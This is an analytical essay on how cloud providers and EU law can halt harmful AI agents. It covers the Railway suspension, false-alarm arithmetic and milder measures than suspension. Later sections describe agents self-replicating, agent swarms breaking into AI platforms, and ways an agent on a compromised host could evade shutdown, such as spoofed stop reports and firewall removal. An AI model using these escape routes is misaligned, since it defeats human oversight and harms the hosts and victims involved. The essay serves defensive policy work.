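National courts and authorities can order a host to act against specific illegal content. Their power to do so must come from another EU or national law, but the Act standardises the orders, for example by requiring the authority to explain why the content is illegal and where to find it. The host must then tell the authority without undue delay whether and when it complied. Authorities can also order a host to provide information about a particular customer.

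Anyone else can send a notice, and hosts must provide an easy electronic way to do so. The Act requires a timely and careful decision but sets no fixed deadline. A sufficiently precise notice also affects the host's liability. Hosts are normally exempt from liability for what customers store, but they can lose this exemption if they know about illegal activity or content and don't act quickly. Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make the host liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national law, but the risk gives the host a good reason to review the notice.

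The Act covers some agents more clearly than others. It defines illegal content as information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity". A phishing page an agent has put online clearly qualifies, and a stolen customer database on its disk might too. An agent that guesses passwords may have neither. Its program could be lawful open-source software and its model a lawful download, so the only illegal thing would be what the running process does to someone else's computer.

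A victim could argue that the program is information connected with an illegal activity. That seems a reasonable reading, but the Act's procedures are written for items that can be found and removed or blocked. The liability rule helps the victim more because it mentions illegal activity as well as content, so a host that knows about the password-guessing would be unwise to rely on its exemption from liability.

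If the agent attacks a hospital, the host may also have to report it. A host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or courts. It doesn't have to look for such crimes, because the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers. Reporting the crime doesn't stop the server, but the Act leaves national courts and authorities free to order a host to end an infringement under their own law. If the host won't act, a victim in Munich would ask a German court for an order, and how fast the agent stops would depend on German procedure.

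## What does a mistaken suspension cost?

When a provider suspends an account on its own authority, nobody outside the company checks the decision before it takes effect. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended Railway, a hosting platform with more than three million users. Google restored Railway's access to its account within 20 minutes, but the platform took about eight hours to recover.

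### Railway, May 2026

Railway lets developers put applications online without managing servers. It runs them partly on its own hardware and partly on machines rented from AWS and Google Cloud. Railway says it spent about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack (2026). Google's customer was Railway, not the people whose applications ran there.

The times below come from Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account.

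| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May, 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:11 | The dashboard returns errors and users can't log in |
| 22:19 | Railway identifies the suspension as the cause |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket with Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores account access, but the machines are still stopped and the disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Applications on AWS and on Railway's own hardware start to become unreachable |
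| 23:54 | All disks are ready, but the network is still down |
| 20 May, 01:38 | Networking works again |
| 04:00 | The dashboard works, while some applications are still coming back |
| 06:14 | Railway counts the outage as over and keeps monitoring |

Railway also gives 22:20 as the time of the suspension, which can't be right if the failures it caused began ten minutes earlier. Either way, users were locked out about a minute after the first sign of trouble. Undoing the suspension took much longer than imposing it because Railway had to wait for disks, machines and networking to recover separately.

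The suspension also cut off applications on machines that Google didn't own. Applications on AWS and on Railway's hardware kept running, but the system that directed visitors to them relied on a directory hosted at Google Cloud. When the saved copies of that directory expired, every application in every region became unreachable. The platform hosted around 10 million services, interfaces and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). One harmless tenant, the app Quick Reads, had its first downtime because of the suspension (Birchler, 2026, *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours*).

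An AI agent on AWS or Railway's own hardware could perhaps have kept working throughout the outage. Unlike a website, which needs visitors to reach it, an agent mostly makes outgoing calls to its model and to other companies' services.

Railway said Google had suspended it by mistake, in an automated action against many accounts, and had not contacted customers first. Its founder, Jake Cooper, called the incident "beyond insane". The company also accepted responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier.

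Google doesn't appear to have published an incident report. TechRadar learned that Google had seen a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts, and had warned the affected users. That conflicts with Railway's account, and no public evidence shows which version is correct.

A hosting platform could easily look like a mining operation. Google infers mining partly from unusual processor use and the rapid creation of virtual machines (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats*). Railway had started renting extra capacity from Google earlier in the year to meet demand. This explanation for the suspension is only a guess, and a few of Railway's tenants may really have been mining.

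### Earlier suspensions at Google Cloud

In 2016, Google emailed the healthcare research startup CareSet to warn that one of the company's systems seemed to be attacking outsiders. CareSet's staff couldn't make sense of the email or open the remedy it linked to, and after three days Google shut down the company's services, which were inaccessible for a day. The founder, Fred Trotter, at first blamed a false alarm but later admitted that a configuration error had let others misuse the company's sites, according to Darrow (2016), in *Here's Why Google Shut Down One of Its Cloud Customers*. Google was therefore right about the attacks, though CareSet hadn't meant to launch any.

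Two years later, Google switched off a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*. Google then promised to stop automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they were billed offline. It would give established customers who paid online five days to fix a problem, and have a second person review other cases before suspending the account, according to The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018). Railway, at $2 million a month, would presumably have counted as established. But the promise was about fraud, so a sweep against mining may not have broken it, and Google may have changed the policy since 2018.

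A more recent customer, SSLMate, lost access three times without being told why. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) reported that the last suspension began on a Friday and ended on the following Monday, shortly after the complaint reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. One of SSLMate's customer connections kept working through all three suspensions, although it used the same suspended project as the others. A provider that suspends an account to halt an agent should therefore check that everything has stopped.

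### How many innocent accounts for each harmful agent?

Nobody knows how many cloud accounts run harmful agents, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose that one account in 10,000 does, and that a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of innocent accounts. A provider with a million accounts would get these results:

- harmful accounts flagged: 100 × 99% = 99
- innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
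- innocent accounts flagged for each harmful one: 9,999 / 99 = 101

If the provider suspends every flagged account automatically, it stops 101 innocent customers for each harmful agent. Catching all 100 harmful agents would barely change the ratio. To suspend only one innocent account per harmful one, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

Human review reduces the errors but delays the halt. At ten minutes each, the detector's 10,098 alerts take 1,683 hours to check, or 84 hours with 20 reviewers always on duty. If the alerts arrive together and the reviewers take them in random order, harmful agents run for another 42 hours on average. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time would still suspend about 500 innocent customers, or roughly five for each harmful agent they stop, and would leave about five harmful agents running.

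Complaints can make it much more likely that a flagged account is harmful. If one in five accounts named in a detailed complaint is harmful, then among 1,000 such accounts the same detector would flag 198 of the 200 harmful ones and only eight of the 800 innocent ones. The provider could then act immediately with few mistakes. The real result would probably be somewhat worse, because activities that cause mistaken complaints, such as authorised security tests, may also fool the detector.

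Reseller platforms complicate the calculation because one account covers many people. At the assumed rate, three million users would include about 300 with harmful agents. A detector that flagged the platform's account would be correct in a sense, but suspending the account would cut off about 10,000 harmless users for each harmful one. An intruder can also compromise the platform itself, as happened to Railway in October 2026 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*).

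### Who pays for the mistake?

A wrongly suspended customer often has a weak legal claim, because standard cloud contracts let providers suspend on broad grounds and usually limit what a customer can recover for lost service.

The commercial cost can be much larger. Railway decided to keep Google Cloud only as a backup, which puts at risk a large part of roughly $24 million a year in revenue for Google. Railway lost business too. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) quotes a customer who made an emergency move to Azure, and reports that users couldn't reach their database backups during the outage.

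By contrast, a provider that wrongly suspends a $12-a-month server risks losing $144 a year. Providers therefore have a much stronger financial reason to be careful with large accounts than with small ones. This could protect a harmful agent on a large reseller platform, because the provider would be reluctant to suspend the reseller's account.

If the provider acts too slowly, most of the harm falls on other people, such as the agent's victims. Google Cloud customers whose accounts are hijacked may have to pay the bill, because Google holds them responsible for charges that result from poorly secured resources. In *Final denial on the $13,946 unauthorized Gemini charges*, a customer described how Google refused three times to adjust a bill for its Gemini models. In one refusal, Google said that the account holder was responsible even if someone else had gained access.

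Mining is an exception. In 2023, Google introduced financial protection for customers hit by mining attacks (Fortune, 2023). Google would cover up to $1 million of a customer's bill if mining software got past its detection, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. This gives Google a direct financial reason to find miners quickly. There doesn't seem to be similar cover for people attacked by an agent on a rented server.

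Bad publicity also tends to come from mistaken suspensions. Railway and SSLMate knew whom to blame and had an audience of other developers, whereas someone whose mailbox an agent has raided may never learn which cloud it used. In Europe, at least, the liability rule in the Digital Services Act gives hosts some reason to act quickly.

### Acting first, or giving notice

The main argument for suspending before giving notice is that an agent can finish its task before its operator answers an email. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes attackers who have handed parts of their operations to AI systems that choose their next steps at machine speed. Giving notice also warns an operator who means harm, or an agent that reads the operator's email.

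The CareSet case supports this argument more than Trotter's original complaint suggests. Someone really was misusing the company's systems, and because Google gave three days' notice, those systems kept running while CareSet tried to understand the warning. If Google had isolated the misconfigured system on the first day, it could have protected outsiders sooner and left CareSet's archives accessible.

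The case for giving notice before a suspension rests largely on how few flagged accounts are harmful. If only one in 102 is, most suspended customers have done nothing wrong, and they may be able to explain the activity in a minute, for example as an authorised security test. The anonymous wind-farm customer objected, "You just can't turn things off and then ask for an explanation."

If an agent is in the middle of a break-in, the provider probably has to suspend the customer before hearing an appeal, but it should then hear the appeal quickly. An older version of Google's policy FAQ said staff would answer most appeals within two business days. By May 2026 the wait could be as long as three weeks, and a Google Cloud community manager warned that submitting a second appeal could reset a customer's place in the queue.

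Customers who are locked out of their logs also struggle to write a good appeal, because Google asks what caused the problem and what they have done to fix it. During SSLMate's first suspension, Google required an email from the address associated with the account and then rejected the message because it had disabled that address.

Another customer, in the forum post *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days with no clear path*, accepted that Google must stop malicious traffic but asked for restricted administrator access and clear timelines. This seems reasonable, since the provider could still halt the agent immediately while the customer investigated and exported data. The provider would need to limit that access carefully, because whoever hijacked the account might also have the administrator's password.

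### Stopping less than the whole account

False alarms cost customers less when the provider uses a milder measure than suspension. Suppose a wrongful account suspension costs an innocent customer $500 on average, and isolating one server for an hour costs $20. If the provider acts against 101 innocent accounts for each harmful one, suspension costs innocent customers $50,500 per agent stopped, while isolation costs them about $2,000. Some agents would do more than $50,500 of damage before a reviewer reached them, but many would do less.

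The $20 figure depends on the provider reviewing the case within an hour. To clear all 10,098 alerts that quickly, it would need almost 1,700 reviewers working at once. The provider would first have to reduce false alarms or let customers confirm harmless activity by phone.

Isolating one instance is the best default when the provider knows which instance is involved. It leaves the customer's other instances running and is easy to undo. But if the isolated instance runs the customer's only database, isolating it may still halt the customer's whole business.

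Blocking only outgoing connections is milder still for many websites, which could keep answering visitors even if they couldn't charge a card. If the block also closed connections that were already open, it would stop agents that call a model over the internet, including harmless ones. The provider could instead block traffic only to the victim named in a complaint. This would barely affect an innocent customer, but a harmful agent could move on to another target.

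Taking a snapshot, a copy of the machine's disk, before stopping the machine protects the customer's work if someone later deletes the machine and preserves evidence for an appeal, but the customer still goes offline. An ordinary disk snapshot leaves out whatever is in memory. During an attack, the provider should usually isolate the machine from the network before taking the snapshot, so that copying a large disk doesn't delay the halt. However, the agent may notice the lost connection and delete its files before they are copied.

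Resellers that use Google's billing system for partners can also suspend a customer's sub-account. The customer then can't create new virtual machines, but existing services stay up, according to Google Cloud. This wouldn't halt a running agent, but it might have limited the damage from one like the DN42 agent, which kept launching more machines.

In August 2026, three months after the Railway outage, Google said that it throttles or isolates suspicious traffic where possible and suspends a project only as a last resort, Mitchell reported. If the customer were a platform like Railway, Google could isolate the suspicious machines and ask the platform which tenants were using them. Google would still need someone at the platform to answer quickly, and a way to act alone if nobody did.

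## Does stopping an agent at one provider keep it stopped?

A suspension applies to one account at one company, so it doesn't prevent anyone from running the same agent somewhere else. The argument that it therefore achieves little has three premises:

1. The operator, or the agent itself, can rent another machine from another provider.
2. Some providers ask new customers for little identification.
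3. Providers rarely tell one another whom they have cut off.

How much a suspension achieves depends on how long a restart takes compared with a halt:

share of time the agent runs = time to halt / (time to halt + time to restart)

Suppose each host takes 34 hours to stop a password-guessing agent, and the operator needs one hour to set it up at the next host. The agent then runs for 34 of every 35 hours, or 97% of the time. If the operator needed two days to restart it, the agent would run 41% of the time. If hosts also stopped it after one hour, it would run only 2% of the time.

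### Can the agent come back elsewhere?

Many operators wouldn't try to restart an agent after a provider halted it. None of the people renting machines in the published 2026 cases had set out to do harm, and someone who learns that their agent has been breaking into other companies will usually want it to stay off. Halting the agent at one provider is probably enough for these operators.

Operators who mean harm are more persistent, like the cryptocurrency miners who collected new cloud keys every day.

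An agent would find it harder to restart itself. Once the provider stops the agent program, the agent can't rent a new server, so it would have to arrange a replacement beforehand. The DN42 agent had the access to do this, since it was already launching machines on its operator's AWS account. But those machines all belonged to one account, so AWS could have found them easily.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed, in experiments on machines set up for the purpose, that publicly available models could copy themselves to other machines. Defenders would then have to disable every copy, and a copy at another company would be much harder to find.

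No agent is known to have done this outside an experiment. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that agents have broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept running on OpenAI's machines. According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, they did not copy the model's parameters or look for other machines to run it on, so OpenAI could have shut them down at any time.

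### What providers ask of new customers

Policies vary within each group of providers and change often, but the typical requirements look like this:

| | Hyperscalers | GPU rental providers | GPU marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Email address, phone number, billing details | Email address and billing details; a signed contract for large orders | Usually an email address |
| Paying | A card, or invoices for established companies | A card or prepaid credit for single machines, invoices for large orders | Usually prepaid credit |
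| Getting powerful GPUs | New customers often have to request a higher limit | Often immediate for one machine; sales staff handle clusters | Immediate if a host has one free |
| Who holds the customer's details | The provider | The provider | The marketplace, while the machine's owner may know very little |

The hyperscalers ask customers for the most information, but the differences between the three groups are smaller than one might expect. A working payment card doesn't establish who the customer is. None of the groups routinely asks ordinary customers for a government identity document, although a provider may ask for one when a payment looks suspicious. US law doesn't generally require providers to ask for one, because the 2024 know-your-customer proposal never became a rule.

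How closely providers check a customer depends more on the size of the order than on the type of provider. A company that wants 500 GPUs has to negotiate with people who will ask who it is and whether it can pay. Someone who wants a small server can choose from a great many ordinary web hosts, most of which don't rent out GPUs.

Stricter checks at most providers wouldn't be enough to keep a banned operator offline, because the operator needs only one provider to accept them. Suppose 100 providers each have a 99% chance of recognising and refusing the operator, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so an operator who tries them all has about a 63% chance of getting back online. A few hosts, such as RedVDS, also accept customers whom others would refuse.

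### Do providers warn one another?

Providers mostly do not disclose suspensions, and there seems to be no shared list of customers they have cut off for running harmful agents.

Providers can be slow to share information even when they are the victims. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), by Read and McCarthy of the cloud security company Wiz, collects a series of break-ins at companies that host or support AI applications. One was at Brev, an NVIDIA service, where the unauthorised access ended on 20 October. When Wiz added the case on 2 November, Brev had not published any indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that would help other companies recognise the same intruder. Read and McCarthy also complained that few reports connected the attacks.

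There are exceptions. Zeabur, another of the victims, published a full account of its break-in. When an intruder got into the hosting platform Railway that month, the company told AI model suppliers to cancel all the keys that might have leaked (Cooper, 2026, *Security Disclosure*). The warning was useful because a supplier can cancel a key without judging anyone's behaviour. A warning about a suspended customer is harder to act on, because the customer may be innocent and privacy law may limit what the provider can pass on.

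Providers also compete, and sometimes have reason to distrust one another. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reported that a Railway engineer had tested AI agents on Primcloud, a smaller competitor. Primcloud's founder said that the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, although no data was lost. A company in Primcloud's position might understandably not want to send Railway a list of its customers.

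The argument is therefore fairly strong when a determined operator runs a small agent, but weaker for agents that need a lot of hardware or depend on a particular company's model.

### What makes a restart harder

Some agents need much more than a small server. If an open-weight model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the model needs about 1,000 GB of memory. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 GB, so the operator needs at least eight of them:

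1,000 / 141 ≈ 7.1

A server with eight H200s costs $576 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. A determined criminal could afford that, and many providers rent out such servers. If a fleet of agents needs 100 of these servers, they are harder to replace, because few companies have 800 suitable GPUs free at short notice, and those that do will normally want a contract. Losing that capacity could stop the fleet for weeks. But smaller open-weight models run on a single GPU, so an operator might keep going with a less capable one.

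Payment records can help the police connect accounts at different providers, and the card company can block a card everywhere at once. The records are less useful when the operator pays with stolen cards or uses someone else's cloud account, because they then lead to the victim instead of the operator.

Rebuilding the agent takes time if the operator hasn't saved its memory and half-finished work. An operator who expects a suspension will keep a backup, so a suspension does the most damage to operators who didn't plan for one. Those operators are probably also the least likely to be criminals.

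The model endpoint is often a better place to stop an agent for good. If the agent uses a model that only OpenAI serves, OpenAI can cancel the agent's key, and moving the program to another host won't restore access. The operator could try to open a new account, but there are far fewer developers of leading models than hosts. With five developers and the same 99% chance of refusal at each, the operator's chance of getting a new account is about 5%, compared with 63% across 100 hosts.

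Stolen keys weaken this advantage. In one case that Read and McCarthy traced to the October break-ins, someone tested a company's key for Amazon's model service within 30 minutes of its theft. Heavy use began four days later and lasted 30 hours, until the victim's side dealt with the key. An operator with a supply of stolen keys can replace each one that stops working. If an agent runs on an open-weight model on rented GPUs, the host is the only provider that can stop it.

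### Can the host be trusted to act?

So far, the host has been a company that controls its own machines, but that may change. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the next agents to go rogue will try to take over one of the smaller GPU rental companies to run more copies of themselves. He wrote that these companies have limited cybersecurity, urged them to improve it substantially, and asked any company with strong security models to help them.

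An agent that has lost access to its developer's machines needs GPUs, and GPU rental companies have many. Many of these companies are new to the business. MindStudio cites the investor Sarah Guo's observation that AI startups of all kinds have been turning into GPU clouds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the broader prediction in September 2026 that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet within six to twelve months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Neither warning is evidence that an agent has done this, but both came from people who know the technology well.

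#### SemiAnalysis's tests

The best evidence on GPU cloud security comes from *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* by Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026). Their company, SemiAnalysis, rates GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, using the access of an ordinary customer. The testers mostly checked whether providers had installed published security fixes and set up their systems correctly, and didn't look for unknown flaws.

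At some providers, the testers could see information about other customers. One provider's monitoring system used a single access token that could read every customer's records, including those of banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. At another, much of the software was more than two years out of date. Using only two accounts of their own, the testers showed that one customer there could run commands on another's machines. A prominent company that sold access to AI models was using the same shared machines.

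A break-in at such a company could also make harmless agents harmful. An agent that runs without approval prompts carries out the commands in its model's replies. Nanos and colleagues warned that an intruder who controlled the model endpoint could alter those replies and so control agents on computers the provider never rented out.

The providers' responses give some idea of how they might handle an urgent complaint. One fixed its problem within a week, while another needed several reminders over a few months. Some were slow, silent or confrontational until SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team asked twice for a sentence about the testers' findings to be removed or reworded. Every provider had confirmed a fix, or let the testers verify one, within SemiAnalysis's 90-day limit. Ninety days is reasonable for fixing a software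 flaw but far too slow for stopping an agent in the middle of an attack.

Nanos and colleagues describe the worst problems at individual providers, so their results don't give a failure rate for the industry. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these companies. Still, the testers used weaknesses that were already public, and a capable agent could presumably find those too. Azure, one of the hyperscalers, passed four version checks that an unnamed low-rated provider failed, but in other tests it was running an outdated graphics driver.

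#### The break-ins of October 2026

Read and McCarthy first counted nine affected companies: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By 3 November they had added Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. Some of these companies don't rent out machines. OpenCode, for example, makes a coding agent.

The dwell time, meaning how long an intruder had access, is public for only a few of them.

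| Company | Period of unauthorised access | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Brev | 4–20 October | 16 days |
| Chainstack | 29–31 October | About 2 days |
| Railway | 20 October, 07:28 UTC, to 21 October, 09:24 UTC | About 26 hours |

Railway's engineers noticed the intruder after six and a half hours, according to Cooper and colleagues. The attack continued for more than 19 hours after that. The intruder obtained and decrypted stored secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

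Railway was dealing with an intruder in its own systems, so it didn't have to wait for a complaint or worry about upsetting a customer, but it still took most of a day to get the intruder out. Brev's 16 days are more worrying because the break-in may have exposed keys to customers' virtual machines, although the investigation found no evidence of misuse.

Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack. The Fireworks break-in also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber, according to Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*. Zeabur decided to close down because of its own break-in.

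The October intruders searched mainly for keys that gave access to AI models, and nobody has reported that they used the hosts' GPUs to run copies of themselves, so they don't fit Sutskever's prediction exactly. But some got deep enough into the hosts' systems to make the prediction plausible.

#### Why a compromised host may be unable to stop its tenants

To stop a virtual machine, a provider's employee signs in to a control system, which sends the order to software on the physical server. That software stops the machine and reports back. An intruder with an administrator's powers can interfere at each step, for example by locking the employee out, restarting the machine, or making the control system report that a running machine has stopped.

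An agent could start new machines that appear on no customer's bill. Even if the provider then suspended the right account, the agent's copies on those machines could keep running because they don't belong to any account.

Nanos and colleagues found weaknesses that would make such a takeover easier. On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every machine, so anyone who stole it could do almost anything the provider's staff could.

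Another weakness was that, on at least one badly configured server, the customer's machine had a connection to the small computer that some advanced network cards contain. This computer often enforces the firewall between customers, so a harmful agent on the server might be able to remove the network block meant to isolate it. Wiping the server's disk wouldn't necessarily help, since the card stores its own software separately.

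The provider can still unplug the network or cut the power, because neither depends on the control system. But this may also take many uninvolved customers offline, and staff have to work out which machines to unplug when their records may be false. If the provider rents space in somebody else's building, it also has to reach the staff there. The provider can't safely restart the machines until it has removed the intruder.

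Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI developers generally rent whole physical servers and limit the provider's staff to read-only access. This protects the developers' models from a careless or compromised provider, but makes it harder for the provider to halt the developers' agents quickly.

### Acting together

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies signed an open letter on cyber defence. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the letter asked cybersecurity and technology companies to share information about threats with one another, and governments to strengthen the channels for doing so. Nanos and colleagues dismissed the letter as full of clichés. It is vague about what a host should send, to whom and how fast.

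A list of emergency contacts would be the cheapest improvement. Railway had to warn several model suppliers at once, and a tested list of phone numbers would make that faster. Someone would need to call the numbers regularly to check that a person answers, or they could end up as neglected as some abuse mailboxes. The scheme could also set a default action for when nobody answers. MindStudio describes a similar rule at OpenAI, where activity shuts down automatically if no human clears a severe alert about one of its more capable models within 30 minutes. Hosts could likewise isolate a single machine automatically if nobody clears a credible complaint about it in time.

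Providers could share signs of abuse such as stolen keys, the addresses an agent attacks from, and identifying features of its program. These work best when the recipient can check them automatically, as AWS does with the leaked keys that GitHub reports to it. An agent's program is harder to recognise, since the operator can alter it and many harmless customers may use the same one.

Spam blocklists are a large-scale example of sharing information about abuse. Mail companies refuse mail from addresses on lists run by groups such as Spamhaus. A listing can also block mail from a host's honest customers, which gives the host a reason to remove spammers quickly. The lists keep a lot of spam out of inboxes, but spammers still send enormous amounts. A similar list for agents might protect companies from an agent's attacks without halting the agent.

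Cutting off a whole host has had larger but temporary effects. In November 2008, network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host whose customers controlled several of the largest spam botnets. The world's spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost immediately, then returned to its earlier level within about five months. Recovery took months rather than an hour because many operations depended on the same host. Agents spread across hundreds of ordinary hosts have no single point of failure like this, although a large fleet on scarce GPUs might.

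The campaign against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, had a more lasting result. From 2009, security companies and domain registries worked together to block the domain names that the worm's creators could use to send it instructions. The creators largely lost the use of the infected machines, but many stayed infected for years. Cutting off a model endpoint would have a similar effect on agents that depend on it, as the programs would remain on their servers without a model to direct them.

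Common identity checks would make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, especially if providers also shared a list of the people they had banned. Mastercard runs a similar list of merchants whose payment companies have dropped them for reasons such as fraud. Other payment companies check it before accepting a new merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years. A listed merchant can have great trouble finding anyone to process its card payments, even if it didn't deserve to be listed.

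Cloud providers would have to be very careful about whom they put on a shared list, because sharing every automated alert would spread each false alarm across the industry. Even if they listed only customers whom a detector had flagged after a detailed complaint, a few would probably be innocent. They would need a quick way to appeal, and a successful appeal would have to remove them from every provider's list at once.
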